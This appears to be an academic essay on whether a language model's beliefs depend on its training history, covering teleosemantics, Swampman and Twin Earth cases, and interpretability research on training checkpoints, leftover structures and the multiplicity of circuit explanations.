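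Suppose a state inside the navigation assistant becomes active whenever Marsh Street comes up. It might be about the bridge, the words "Marsh Street", or whatever local people have been complaining about online. A psychosemantic theory should give grounds for choosing one of these. On several of the best-known theories, the choice depends on the state's history, which for a network is mostly its training.

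### Correlation and the disjunction problem

A natural first idea is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, from 1981, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ if

$$P(p \mid s, k) = 1,$$

where $k$ stands for background conditions, such as the wiring being intact. Other philosophers ask only that the state make $p$ more probable. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models easily meet conditions of this kind, because probes can read so much from their activations. In the Othello experiment, the probes were wrong about only 1.7 per cent of the squares.

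Jerry Fodor argued in 1987 that correlation is not enough to determine what a brain state represents. Say a state in someone's brain becomes active when they see a dog, and occasionally when they see a horse in poor light. We would normally say they mistook the horse for a dog. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in poor light", and if it represents that, they made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The state also correlates with everything between the dog and the brain, including the reflected light and the image on the retina.

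According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, researchers who compare networks by their patterns of activation face the same problem, and it is worse for large models. The paper describes how Gröger and colleagues proved that the number of chance correlations between a network's activations and any property a researcher might look for increases with the network's size. When they corrected for this, many of the similarities others had reported between large models disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

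### Where the past enters

Dretske appealed to how a state was learned to explain how it can be wrong. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise his view, a state represents what it carried information about at the end of the learning period. If it later becomes active when that thing is absent, it misrepresents.

On this theory, what a network represents depends directly on its training history. The image unit that was shown no foxes in training represents cats, so it is wrong about every fox that users send. Fodor objected that the unit would also have fired for a fox during training if anyone had shown it one, so arguably it only ever carried the information "cat or fox". It is also hard to say when learning ends for a model that goes through pre-training, reinforcement learning and several rounds of fine-tuning.

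Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that a state represents what it correlates with under optimal conditions. On this view, whether a state's history affects what it represents depends on what makes conditions optimal. Stampe took optimal conditions to be the biologically normal ones in which the mechanism that produces the state works well. For a network, the obvious equivalent is conditions like those in training.

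Fodor's own theory doesn't depend on history. He proposed that a concept represents the things that cause it as a matter of natural law, provided that its other causes depend on this link and not the other way round. For example, a painted mule can trigger someone's concept of a zebra, but it would stop doing so if zebras did, whereas zebras would still trigger the concept even if painted mules didn't. These conditions concern only what would trigger the concept now, so a network assembled by chance could satisfy them as well as a trained one.

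Applied to a text-only language model, though, Fodor's test has the awkward result that the model's "zebra" state seems to represent the word rather than the animal. Zebras affect such a model only through what people write. If people stopped using "zebra" for zebras, the word would still trigger the state, but if the word stopped triggering it, the animals couldn't trigger it either. A defender can reply that no single word is essential, because the same state may also respond to a description of a striped horse or to the word in another language. Goldstein and Levinstein report research on one of Anthropic's Claude models in which the same internal features became active for a concept in English, French and Chinese.

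Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, holds that what a state represents depends on its function. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped the owners of past hearts survive and reproduce, which is why hearts still exist. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this to cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution kept these cells because they carried information about edges, so their function is to detect edges, and they therefore represent edges. Learning can confer functions in much the same way within a single lifetime. On this view, what a state represents depends partly on its history.

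Teleosemanticists disagree about which part of a state's history determines what it represents. Toads have a visual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution kept it because it helped them catch flies. Karen Neander looks at what the state has the function of responding to, so she takes it to represent small, dark, moving objects. Millikan looks at what the rest of the animal needs in order to use the state successfully. Swallowing the object benefits the toad only if the object is food, so on her approach the state represents food. A toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake on Millikan's account but not on Neander's. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses Fodor's related complaint that functions leave content indeterminate. Two people could agree on every detail of how a network was trained and still disagree about what one of its states represents.

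### A standard for being wrong

The main reason to appeal to function is that a representation must be able to be wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a stage machine doesn't misrepresent anything. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, by contrast, people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there, and their edge cells can become active as if it were. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as misrepresentation, which requires a standard that the cells have failed to meet. The cells' function supplies that standard. A full list of what activates them would not, because it would include the illusion alongside real edges without marking it as an error.

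We can't decide what a state represents by finding its most frequent cause and counting the other cases as errors. Prey animals, which Coelho Mollo and Millière mention, are an example. An animal that runs from wind in the grass loses a little energy, while one that ignores a real predator may die, so an alarm state can be useful even if it is usually wrong. If wind causes nine alarms in ten, judging by frequency would lead us to say that the state represents wind. But its function is to detect predators, since the correct alarms are why animals still have it.

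Developers could produce something similar on purpose. They might train the navigation assistant to treat a bridge as closed on slight evidence, because a needless detour does much less harm than sending a lorry onto a damaged bridge. Most of its beliefs about closures would then be false. An investigator who assumed that its beliefs were mostly true might decide that the state meant "roadworks nearby". Knowing the training objective would correct this mistake. The finished model also offers a good clue here, since the assistant sends all traffic another way when it is in that state.

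### Two networks with the same weights

Davidson published the best-known duplicate case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. Davidson held that this Swampman would have no thoughts, although it would act just as the man would have. He thought that what a person means depends on what caused them to use their words as they do, which is why he reached this conclusion even though he wanted to interpret people by their behaviour.

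Now compare the navigation assistant with the random file that has the same weights. Suppose this time there was no hoax and the assistant's training text included residents' reports of a real closure.

The two networks are quite similar in their active beliefs. If a driver types that a tree has fallen across Mill Lane, the message produces the same activations in both networks, and a real tree is among the causes each time. On a theory that requires only a present correlation, both networks represent the fallen tree.

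Standing beliefs are different because frozen weights can carry information about the world only through the process that set them. If the bridge had stayed open, residents would have written different things, and training would have produced at least slightly different weights. The random file would have been the same whatever happened on Marsh Street, so its weights carry no information about the bridge. A model's standing beliefs therefore depend on its past even under the plain informational theory, which seemed to concern only the present.

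Nicholas Shea has a more flexible theory, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends for AI. He accepts that a new Swampman would have no settled content. But as it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback, some of its states come to contribute reliably to its successes, and those states acquire content. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* similarly emphasizes what happens after the lightning strike, requiring that content depend on structures "for whose continued presence there is a function-bestowing causal reason".

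A random file with frozen weights can't learn from one conversation to the next. But on Shea's theory, functions can also come from design or from the stabilisation of whatever works. If a company tested the file and kept it because its directions were good, some of the file's states might acquire functions. An interpreter would then need to know about the testing.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a theory on which none of this matters, because a state's meaning comes from its conceptual role, its pattern of relations to other internal states. They conclude that meaning can't be determined from a model's architecture, training data or objective. On their theory, the two networks' states have the same meanings, since identical weights guarantee identical relations.

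| Theory | What gives a state its content | What the random file believes |
|---|---|---|
| Present information | What it correlates with now | What users tell it, but nothing about the bridge |
| Dretske | What it carried information about by the end of learning | Nothing |
| Fodor | The lawful causes on which its other causes depend | The same as the assistant, if beliefs need only the right concepts and causal role |
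| Millikan, Neander | Its function, which comes from past selection or learning | Nothing |
| Shea | Its function, which can also come from design or successful use | Nothing at first, perhaps something later |
| Conceptual role | Its relations to other internal states | The same as the assistant |
| Interpretivism based on prediction | Whatever best predicts behaviour | The same as the assistant |

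Teleosemantics can deny beliefs to a perfect duplicate of a believer. Many people find this absurd, and *Making AI Intelligible* calls it an arguably bad consequence of the theory. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is an empirical theory of what representation is, just as "water is H₂O" is a theory of what water is. A liquid with a different chemistry would not be water, even if it looked exactly like water.

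Dretske's own duplicate case makes the denial easier to accept. He imagined a whirlwind assembling an exact copy of his Toyota. Suppose a pointer on the copy's dashboard stays at "full" as the tank empties. Nobody put the pointer there to show the fuel level, so it isn't a broken fuel gauge, though it looks like one. If it had moved with the fuel, that would have been luck.

A theory can also keep functions without basing them on history. Richmond notes in *What really lives in the swamp* that Swampman poses no threat to theories with "forward-looking" functions, such as Bence Nanay's, where a trait's function depends roughly on what it would contribute to future success. On such a theory, a random file doing the assistant's job would have the same functions as the assistant. This is probably the most serious gap in the argument for the constitutive claim, because someone can accept that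 error requires a function without accepting that a function requires a history. The usual reply is that a function should explain why a thing is there, and effects it has not yet had can't explain that.

*Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a compromise. On this view, Swampman's thoughts have meaning because it makes sense to explain them as optimised to match the world, much as the desire to win explains a grandmaster's moves. One reader objected that this is no longer teleosemantics, because Swampman never went through any such optimisation. Another comment suggests that anyone who imagines a Swampman with a coherent brain supplies the optimisation by choosing that brain over all the useless ones lightning might have made.

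Someone would have to choose the weights. A network of 375 billion weights, at 16 bits each, takes 6 trillion bits, so the chance of getting one particular file at random is one in a number with about 1.8 trillion digits. No investigator will ever find such a file by luck, so the Swampman case matters mainly for deciding what content is. Real models have all been trained, and for them the more useful question is what function training gave their states.

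### What prediction selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is close enough to natural selection to confer functions. Weights that reduce the loss tend to stay, much as traits that help an animal survive do. Mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm moves each weight in a direction that should reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that on some prominent theories, such as Shea's, learning is enough to confer functions, even without selection.

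Identifying what the states are selected *for* is harder. The pre-training loss measures only whether the model gave the right token a high probability. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) stresses that the probability of words drives each update. Pre-training therefore does not select against a probable continuation for being false. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise finds it difficult to identify a function in pre-training that involves the world.

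Training a model to predict text could still select for tracking the world. Evolution selects animals only for reproduction, but a toad's visual state represents flies, or small dark objects, because responding to them helped toads reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that representing some physics would similarly help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that developers trained a model to predict tokens, that it can do nothing else. The objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system does.

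Training can select a state for tracking something, though, only if that thing made a difference to success. This condition is easiest to meet in a board game such as Othello. The legal moves depend on where the pieces are, so a network that keeps track of the board can predict moves in games it has never seen. In their later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue "more tentatively" that prediction alone can be enough in cases like this. But Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are a kind of language, in which some moves are grammatical and others are not. So even in the best example of prediction selecting for facts about a world, that world is very close to being a pattern in the text.

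The Marsh Street bridge is a less promising case. Once we know what residents wrote, whether the bridge was really closed makes no further difference to the loss, so a state that tracked the reports would have done just as well in training as one that tracked the bridge, even if all the reports were false. The layout of the town is somewhere in between. Thousands of bus timetables, property listings and sets of directions depend on it in different ways, and a rough internal map might be the most efficient way to predict them all. So it may be a mistake to ask whether pre-training gives a model beliefs about the world in general, since it could do so for the layout of the town and not for the closure of one bridge.

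Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument relies mainly on fine-tuning. In the common method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second network to predict the rankings, then train the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so internal states that help produce true answers can persist because of what they indicate about the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* also holds that fine-tuning, unlike pre-training, tends to select against outputs because they are false or incoherent.

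*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing what humans believe. For example, a rater who has read that a bridge is closed will reward the answer "closed" whether or not it is, so training selects for agreement with the rater.

This objection is strong where raters go by what they already think, and weaker where they check. In some reinforcement learning a program scores the answer, for example by running the code the model wrote, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of that answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to recent models for robots, whose training connects perception and action with success at a physical task. People also depend heavily on what others believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people have never encountered enriched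 uranium, but their thoughts about it are about uranium and not about what physicists say.

If these arguments are right, the content of a state can depend on the stage of training that shaped it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 version also counted examples in a prompt as a source of temporary functions, since a model can learn a task from them without any change to its weights. They say that none of this shows that models know or understand anything. To believe that a bridge is closed, a model needs more than states that are about bridges. Among other things, it needs some way of representing that the bridge *is* closed. *Making AI Intelligible* borrows from teleosemantics to explain how a state could do that.

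### Narrow content and the charge of idleness

Externalism is the view that the content of a mental state can depend on the thinker's surroundings. It owes much to a 1975 example from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where a liquid with a different chemical make-up, XYZ, looks and tastes exactly like water. When people there say "water", they refer to XYZ.

A Twin Earth version of the case fits language models better than Swampman does, because both duplicates have a training history. Suppose that Twin Earth has its own Marsh Street bridge and that its people write exactly the same texts as we do. Developers there train a network on those texts from the same random seed as ours and get the same weights. It is natural to say that each network has beliefs about the bridge on its own planet. If both believe that their bridge is closed, and only ours is open, then our network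 is wrong and theirs is right.

According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Steffen Koch holds a related view about names: a model's names refer to things through chains of communication that go back to the people who wrote the posts it was trained on. The article rejects such chains and appeals instead to the designers' intentions, but these are also facts about how the model came to be. Both accounts concern what *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) calls referential grounding, the connection between a model's states or outputs and things outside the model. That paper distinguishes this from relational grounding, which concerns how linguistic or internal representations relate to one another.

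Chalmers suggests that interpreters can deal with externalism by adding facts about the environment or by settling for narrow content. He admits that it may be unclear which environmental facts to specify and that some may be unknown. He also suggests combining the two approaches, using environmental facts where interpreters have them and more general descriptions where they don't. Only the narrow option requires no facts about the past. An interpreter who adds facts about training in effect accepts the constitutive claim about wide content and treats the training data as one more input.

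On the narrow option, our network and its twin both believe that the bridge people call "the Marsh Street bridge" is closed. This description predicts all their answers. But a teleosemanticist can ask what makes one of their states mean *bridge* and another mean *closed*. If the answer is function, the narrow description also relies on history.

Chalmers would look to something like conceptual role here, as Piantadosi and Hill do. But the relations between internal states leave much about their meaning undetermined. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of directions on small grids of text. The model could work out directions it had not been shown, even when the experimenters rotated the whole system of directions. This impressive result also illustrates the problem, because north, east, south and west are related to one another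 in the same way after a quarter turn. The relations between four internal states therefore can't determine which of them means north.

A defender of conceptual role would add more relations, such as that the sun rises in the east. This narrows down what a state could mean only if the states for *sun* and *rises* already have their meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an old result that it is trivially easy to find some mapping between a structure and a set of things. A model's web of concepts is so rich that it may have only one sensible mapping onto our world, but we would still need to know what makes a mapping sensible. Possible answers include past selection and present causal links.

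Another objection is that the constitutive claim makes no difference to anything. The assistant and its random duplicate give the same answer to every question, so saying that only one of them has beliefs doesn't help anyone predict anything.

The best teleosemantic response is that we use beliefs to explain why someone succeeds or fails, as well as to predict behaviour. The assistant is right about thousands of roads because training shaped its states to fit reports about those roads, while the random file is right about the same roads by coincidence. The assistant's answer about the bridge is evidence because of how training led it to give that answer. Someone who had checked a hundred of the assistant's answers and knew how it was trained would have good reason to trust the next one. The same hundred checks on a file known only to be random would give much less reason to trust its next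 answer.

This shows that history matters for trust. It is less clear that history matters for content, because a lucky belief is still a belief. The Twin Earth case supports the teleosemanticist better, because one of its two networks is right and the other is wrong. A defender of narrow content can compare them to two people in different towns who both think "it's raining here". They think the same thing, but only one of them is right, and to find out which, we have to know where each of them is. So to check a network's belief, both sides need to know which bridge its training text was about. They disagree about whether that fact is part of the belief or part of its circumstances, and the disagreement may be partly verbal.

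### What an interpreter would need to know

If the constitutive claim is true, an interpreter needs to know what each stage of training rewarded, who or what did the scoring, and which possibilities the training data distinguished. If a unit was trained on both cats and foxes and learned to fire only for cats, there is much stronger reason to say it represents cats than if its training data had no foxes. For names, the interpreter also needs to know where the text came from. Many towns have a Marsh Street, and the source helps determine which one the name refers to.

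Most of the remaining history matters much less. The random seed and the exact order of the batches affect the final weights, but usually not what a state was selected for. The order of the stages can matter, because fine-tuning may give an existing state a new function. On Dretske's theory, the end of learning is what counts, so an interpreter would look mainly at the later stages.

A summary of the data would therefore often be enough. One line stating that the posts came from residents of a particular town would establish which bridge the assistant's belief is about. But whoever writes a summary has to guess what future interpreters will ask. A summary that reads "two million pictures of household pets" leaves open whether any of them showed a fox. A searchable copy of the data would be much better for answering such questions.

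Researchers still have to study the finished model to match facts about its training data to a particular state in the network. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends tracing how later parts of a network use a state, and Millière and Buckner argue that the conditions of pre-training are often not enough to settle what a model can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of these systems could be partly "alien", because training may reward the systems for tracking features of the world that people have no words for.

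Under Chalmers' mixed approach, a thought logger can still write an entry when the training records are missing. With the records, an entry might read: "Judgment: the Marsh Street bridge in Ashford is closed." Without them, it might read: "Judgment: the bridge that the training text called the Marsh Street bridge is closed." The second entry is just as useful for predicting what the assistant will tell a driver, but someone checking whether the belief was true wouldn't know which bridge to look at.

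## The case that the finished model misleads those who study it alone

Someone can reject teleosemantics and still think investigators need to study training. Even if a model's beliefs depend only on its present weights, people who examine those weights could mistake a by-product of training for something the model relies on. Defenders of the evidential claim think this mistake is common and that looking at earlier stages of training is one of the best ways to catch it.

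In *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticises methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. She compares them to an old European belief that birds raising cuckoo chicks were showing Christian hospitality. Anyone could watch a bird feeding the chick, but it takes some knowledge of how cuckoos evolved to see that the cuckoo is exploiting the bird.

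### Leftovers and side effects

Saphra thinks researchers often find a striking pattern in a finished network and assume it exists to do what it appears to do. But the pattern may have other explanations, as structures produced by evolution do. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. It may depend on something that developed earlier, as complex eyes depend on simple light sensing. It may have crowded out a competing structure, or be a side effect, like the large share of DNA that has no influence on the body.

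Saphra's best example of a leftover is the selective neuron. In networks that classify images, some neurons respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and hardly at all to others. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she explains that networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training. This is evidence against the natural assumption that a network uses such a neuron to recognise cats. Biderman and colleagues cite later research that identified the neurons as a remnant of early training. On some theories of content, a selective neuron might well represent cats. But if the network doesn't use it, an investigator who infers the network's judgments from it will sometimes get them wrong.

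In other cases, two explanations fit the finished model equally well. Researchers have found that a language model's representations of two words tend to be closer together when the words are closely linked in the grammar of a sentence. The model might be representing grammatical structure, or it might only be tracking how often words occur together, since closely linked words such as "football" and "match" tend to do so often. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more convincing for some models because they learn short phrases first, and learn long-distance connections more easily when they can build them out of familiar short phrases. This is useful evidence, though an investigator could also try to separate the explanations by testing the finished model on grammatical phrases that almost never occur.

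She asks only that researchers who analyse a trained model repeat the analysis on several checkpoints and see whether their interpretation still makes sense. She and her co-authors did this when their fine-tuned models fell into clusters, to make sure that one cluster was not just models that were learning more slowly.

Saphra also concedes two things to people who study only finished models. Watching a model train doesn't establish what causes what, so causal claims still need interventions. And some claims need no information about training, such as the claim that a neuron activates when some property is present or that a model contains some piece of information. This second concession covers much of what probes do. Feng and colleagues could show that a model's activations contained the information that Carol lives in Italy without knowing anything about how the model was trained. Saphra's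 warning applies more to claims about what a model does with its information, which include claims about belief, because a belief has to guide what the model does.

### An experiment on grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed experiment in support of this view, though the models were very small by current standards. The experiment used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides.

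Earlier researchers had noticed that some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might link "nests" to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". Removing these heads from a finished model did more damage than removing others. This was weak evidence that the model relied on them for grammar, because removing a leftover structure could also do damage if other parts of the network had become entangled with it.

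Chen and colleagues measured this syntactic attention by finding the best head for each grammatical relation and counting how often its strongest link was to the right word. To measure grammatical ability, they used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model got a pair right if it assigned a higher probability to the correct sentence.

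Researchers first compared 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Models with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar or at predicting hidden words. Someone who had only these finished models would have had little reason to think syntactic attention mattered.

Training looked very different. The loss fell steeply somewhere between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention rose abruptly at the start of this fall, and grammatical ability improved sharply soon afterwards. The same sequence occurred in all three closely monitored runs.

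This could still have been a coincidence of timing, so Chen and colleagues intervened in training. They added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The sum is over pairs of grammatically linked words, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention that any head gives to the link between them. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. They trained three models in each condition and got these average results.

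| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Models trained with the penalty throughout never showed the sudden improvement in grammar. Their loss did begin to fall faster at about 6,000 steps, as they learned a different strategy that seems to have relied more on distant words. Removing the penalty while they were learning this strategy produced the worst models. Removing it much later was less harmful, but by then the models could no longer make the usual jump in syntactic attention. A brief penalty at the start of training gave a small early advantage, which had disappeared by 300,000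 steps.

The comparison of finished models probably didn't show the connection because all 25 had plenty of syntactic attention. In the models that Chen and colleagues rewarded for it, grammar improved before syntactic attention had stopped rising, which suggests that a model needs only a certain amount and that more makes no difference.

The penalty may have disrupted more than grammar, since grammatically linked words are often neighbours and attention between neighbours has many other uses. Chen and colleagues concede that the real cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention. But when they shifted the time at which syntactic attention appeared, grammar still improved only afterwards, which supports their account.

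The experiment provides good evidence that BERT needs syntactic attention to *learn* grammar in the usual way. It mostly supports the explanatory claim, because it helps to explain where the finished model's abilities came from. It doesn't establish that the finished model still depends on syntactic attention, and Chen and colleagues think that models eventually find other ways to represent some of what they learned through it. The experiment supports the evidential claim more narrowly, by revealing a connection that a reasonable comparison of finished models didn't show.

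In *Misleading Endpoints*, a talk given the following year, Chen added a case in which theory was misleading. The optimal model for the training objective differed dramatically from the model that training produced, and the way the model learned different parts of the data explained the difference. This is also a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a model's beliefs from its training objective, because training may not produce what the objective would ideally reward.

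### Leftovers that affect unfamiliar inputs

Saphra and others have since studied how leftover structures affect a finished model's behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. Every training example fitted two rules. On the counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. On the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening one. The researchers kept strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as "())(", for testing.

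Most of the networks followed one of the two rules on the new strings. A few used a much cruder shortcut and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They couldn't have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, because their accuracy there was nearly perfect and the shortcut would have misclassified half of the unacceptable ones. Li and colleagues think the shortcut was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they were trained on. Training checkpoints support this, since similar networks often behaved as if they used the shortcut before settling on the counting rule.

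Unlike a harmless tailbone, this leftover controlled the network's output whenever the input was strange enough. An investigator who tested only familiar strings would have found no trace of it in the network's behaviour. Tests on strings like "())(" would have exposed it without any checkpoints, but only if the investigator had thought to try them.

The same experiment complicates the use of interventions. Some attention heads tracked where a string broke the nesting rule, and networks with such heads usually followed that rule on new strings. But when Li and colleagues disabled these heads, they found that some had been working against the rule. The effects of disabling a head were also only weakly related between familiar and unfamiliar strings. The presence of the heads reliably predicted that a network would follow the rule, though the heads did not produce that behavior. The researchers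 could identify this pattern because they had hundreds of networks to compare. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that researchers can rarely examine even a second training run of a large language model.

### Predict, intervene, design

At the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Saphra and five co-authors made a broader case for studying training. Biderman and colleagues criticise what they call the "fix it in post" mentality, named after film-makers' habit of leaving problems to fix after shooting. When a model behaves badly, developers usually fine-tune it or filter its outputs instead of asking how the behaviour arose.

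They propose to measure progress by three abilities, each more demanding than the last. *Predicting* means forecasting some property of a model from its training set-up, ideally before training starts. Developers can already predict the loss using scaling laws, which relate it to model size and the amount of computation. *Intervening* means noticing during training that a model is developing an unwanted property and changing the training in response, for example by adjusting the data before the model memorises private information. *Designing* means choosing the properties first and then building a training process that reliably produces them.

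For the navigation assistant, prediction would mean knowing in advance that a certain set of posts would lead it to believe the Marsh Street bridge is closed. Intervention would mean catching this belief while it was forming, and design would mean building an assistant whose beliefs about bridges follow official notices. Biderman and colleagues don't think these abilities are enough for understanding, since someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing why it develops. They also accept that developers often need quick fixes and can't wait for a complete theory.

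Most of this concerns explaining and controlling models. A thought logger's task is easier in one respect, because it only needs to identify what the model believes now. But Biderman and colleagues also raise a problem for thought logging. Some popular interpretability methods give plausible results even on untrained networks. These include sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most. If a method finds meaningful features in random weights, its findings may reflect patterns in the input text or the researcher's expectations more than anything the model has learned.

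Comparing a model with its untrained version is the simplest way to use its history. It also requires almost nothing from the developer, because anyone who knows a network's design can build a copy with random weights.

### Many explanations of one network

The screening-off argument left open whether investigators can, in practice, work out what a model believes from its weights, which can be very hard to understand. For example, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpretability, describes a network trained on a simple task about whether pairs of things are equal, and notes that looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it uses a particular algorithm.

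Researchers therefore propose an explanation and test it with interventions. A common type of explanation is a circuit, a small part of the network that can perform a task more or less by itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, with an average of more than 500 valid interpretations each in terms of simple logical steps.

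The problem got worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks, so a language model that does many things with the same weights may be less ambiguous than these results suggest. No one can check this directly, because listing all the circuits in a large network is infeasible.

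Another approach is to start with an algorithm and try to match its steps to the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the matching can be as complicated as one likes, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the task. In practice, they could even do this with networks that didn't solve the task. For example, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for completing sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to".

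At later checkpoints in training, simpler and simpler ways of matching the algorithm to the network began to work. The simplest kind tried on the language models, a linear one, came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and its success rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This suggests a test. If an explanation fits a network just as well before the network can do the task as afterwards, the explanation is probably not about how the network does it. This test would eliminate some bad explanations, though it might leave many others.

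Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) extended these concerns to real language models. Mahale applied one set of tools to one small model, GPT-2, and one kind of sentence, about who gave what to whom. He varied only settings that published research had used, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result. He then translated each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Two analysts with different settings would reach different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common attributed it to the late layers.

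Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a task of copying a sequence, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but those found with one kind of word also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits differed because the method was picking different samples from a set of equally good circuits, not because the models handled rare words in their own way.

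Mahale disputes that this explains his own results, because his circuits also behaved differently from one another. The findings may be compatible, because Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the method much the same, while Mahale changed the method. His study covers one model and one task, so it isn't clear how general the problem is.

### From circuits and attention patterns to beliefs

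None of these experiments was about beliefs. An attention head that links "nests" to "ugly" doesn't represent a proposition, and a circuit for copying text is closer to a skill than to an opinion. So we need a further argument to conclude that researchers who misread circuits will also misread beliefs.

The argument fails for many beliefs. All 85 perfect circuits in the tiny network compute the same function, so people who disagree about which one is the real mechanism can still agree on what the network concludes. Similarly, two engineers might disagree about how a chess program evaluates positions but agree that it rates the queen move as winning. If having a belief depends only on how a system behaves, as interpretivists hold, or on a causal role that many mechanisms could fill, then a belief doesn't need a unique mechanism.

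The argument is stronger for intermediate steps than for conclusions. "Exclusive or" can be computed through different intermediate judgments. One method works out that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their network, and both fitted perfectly. Chalmers' reason logging, which would list the judgments that led to a conclusion, therefore faces the problem that different lists can fit the same network. A list of conclusions could avoid this problem.

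Mechanism logging, which would record the parts of the network responsible for each attitude, has a similar problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small language models for facts such as the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. By changing 12 neurons, he could often make a model give the intermediate answer, "France", instead of "Paris". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, he found two non-overlapping sets among the 12 neurons, each enough on its own to change the model's preferred answer. Logging one of these sets as *the* mechanism would have been arbitrary.

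Leftover structures can also mislead someone looking for a model's beliefs. Suppose the navigation assistant first learned from old posts that the bridge was closed, then learned from newer ones that it had reopened. Training might have left the old "closed" state in place and added something that cancels it whenever a driver asks. A probe could then detect "closed" in a model that tells every driver the bridge is open. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use, this state is not a belief if changing it doesn't affect what the assistant does.

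But the brackets experiment suggests that the old state could make a difference in unusual conditions, perhaps when a driver writes in dialect. The assistant would then be disposed to say "open" to most people and "closed" to a few, and the most accurate log entry would mention both. The training history would explain this combination, but whether the assistant has it depends on what the old state does now.

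How much this matters also depends on what counts as a belief. Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist, meaning that they accept a concept if it helps predict behaviour, whether or not it picks out a real mechanism. By that standard, an attention pattern that reliably indicates a network's rule is excellent evidence, even if the pattern itself works against the rule. Someone who wants to change what a model believes also needs to know what the pattern does, because strengthening it could have the opposite of the intended effect.

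### Better experiments on the finished model

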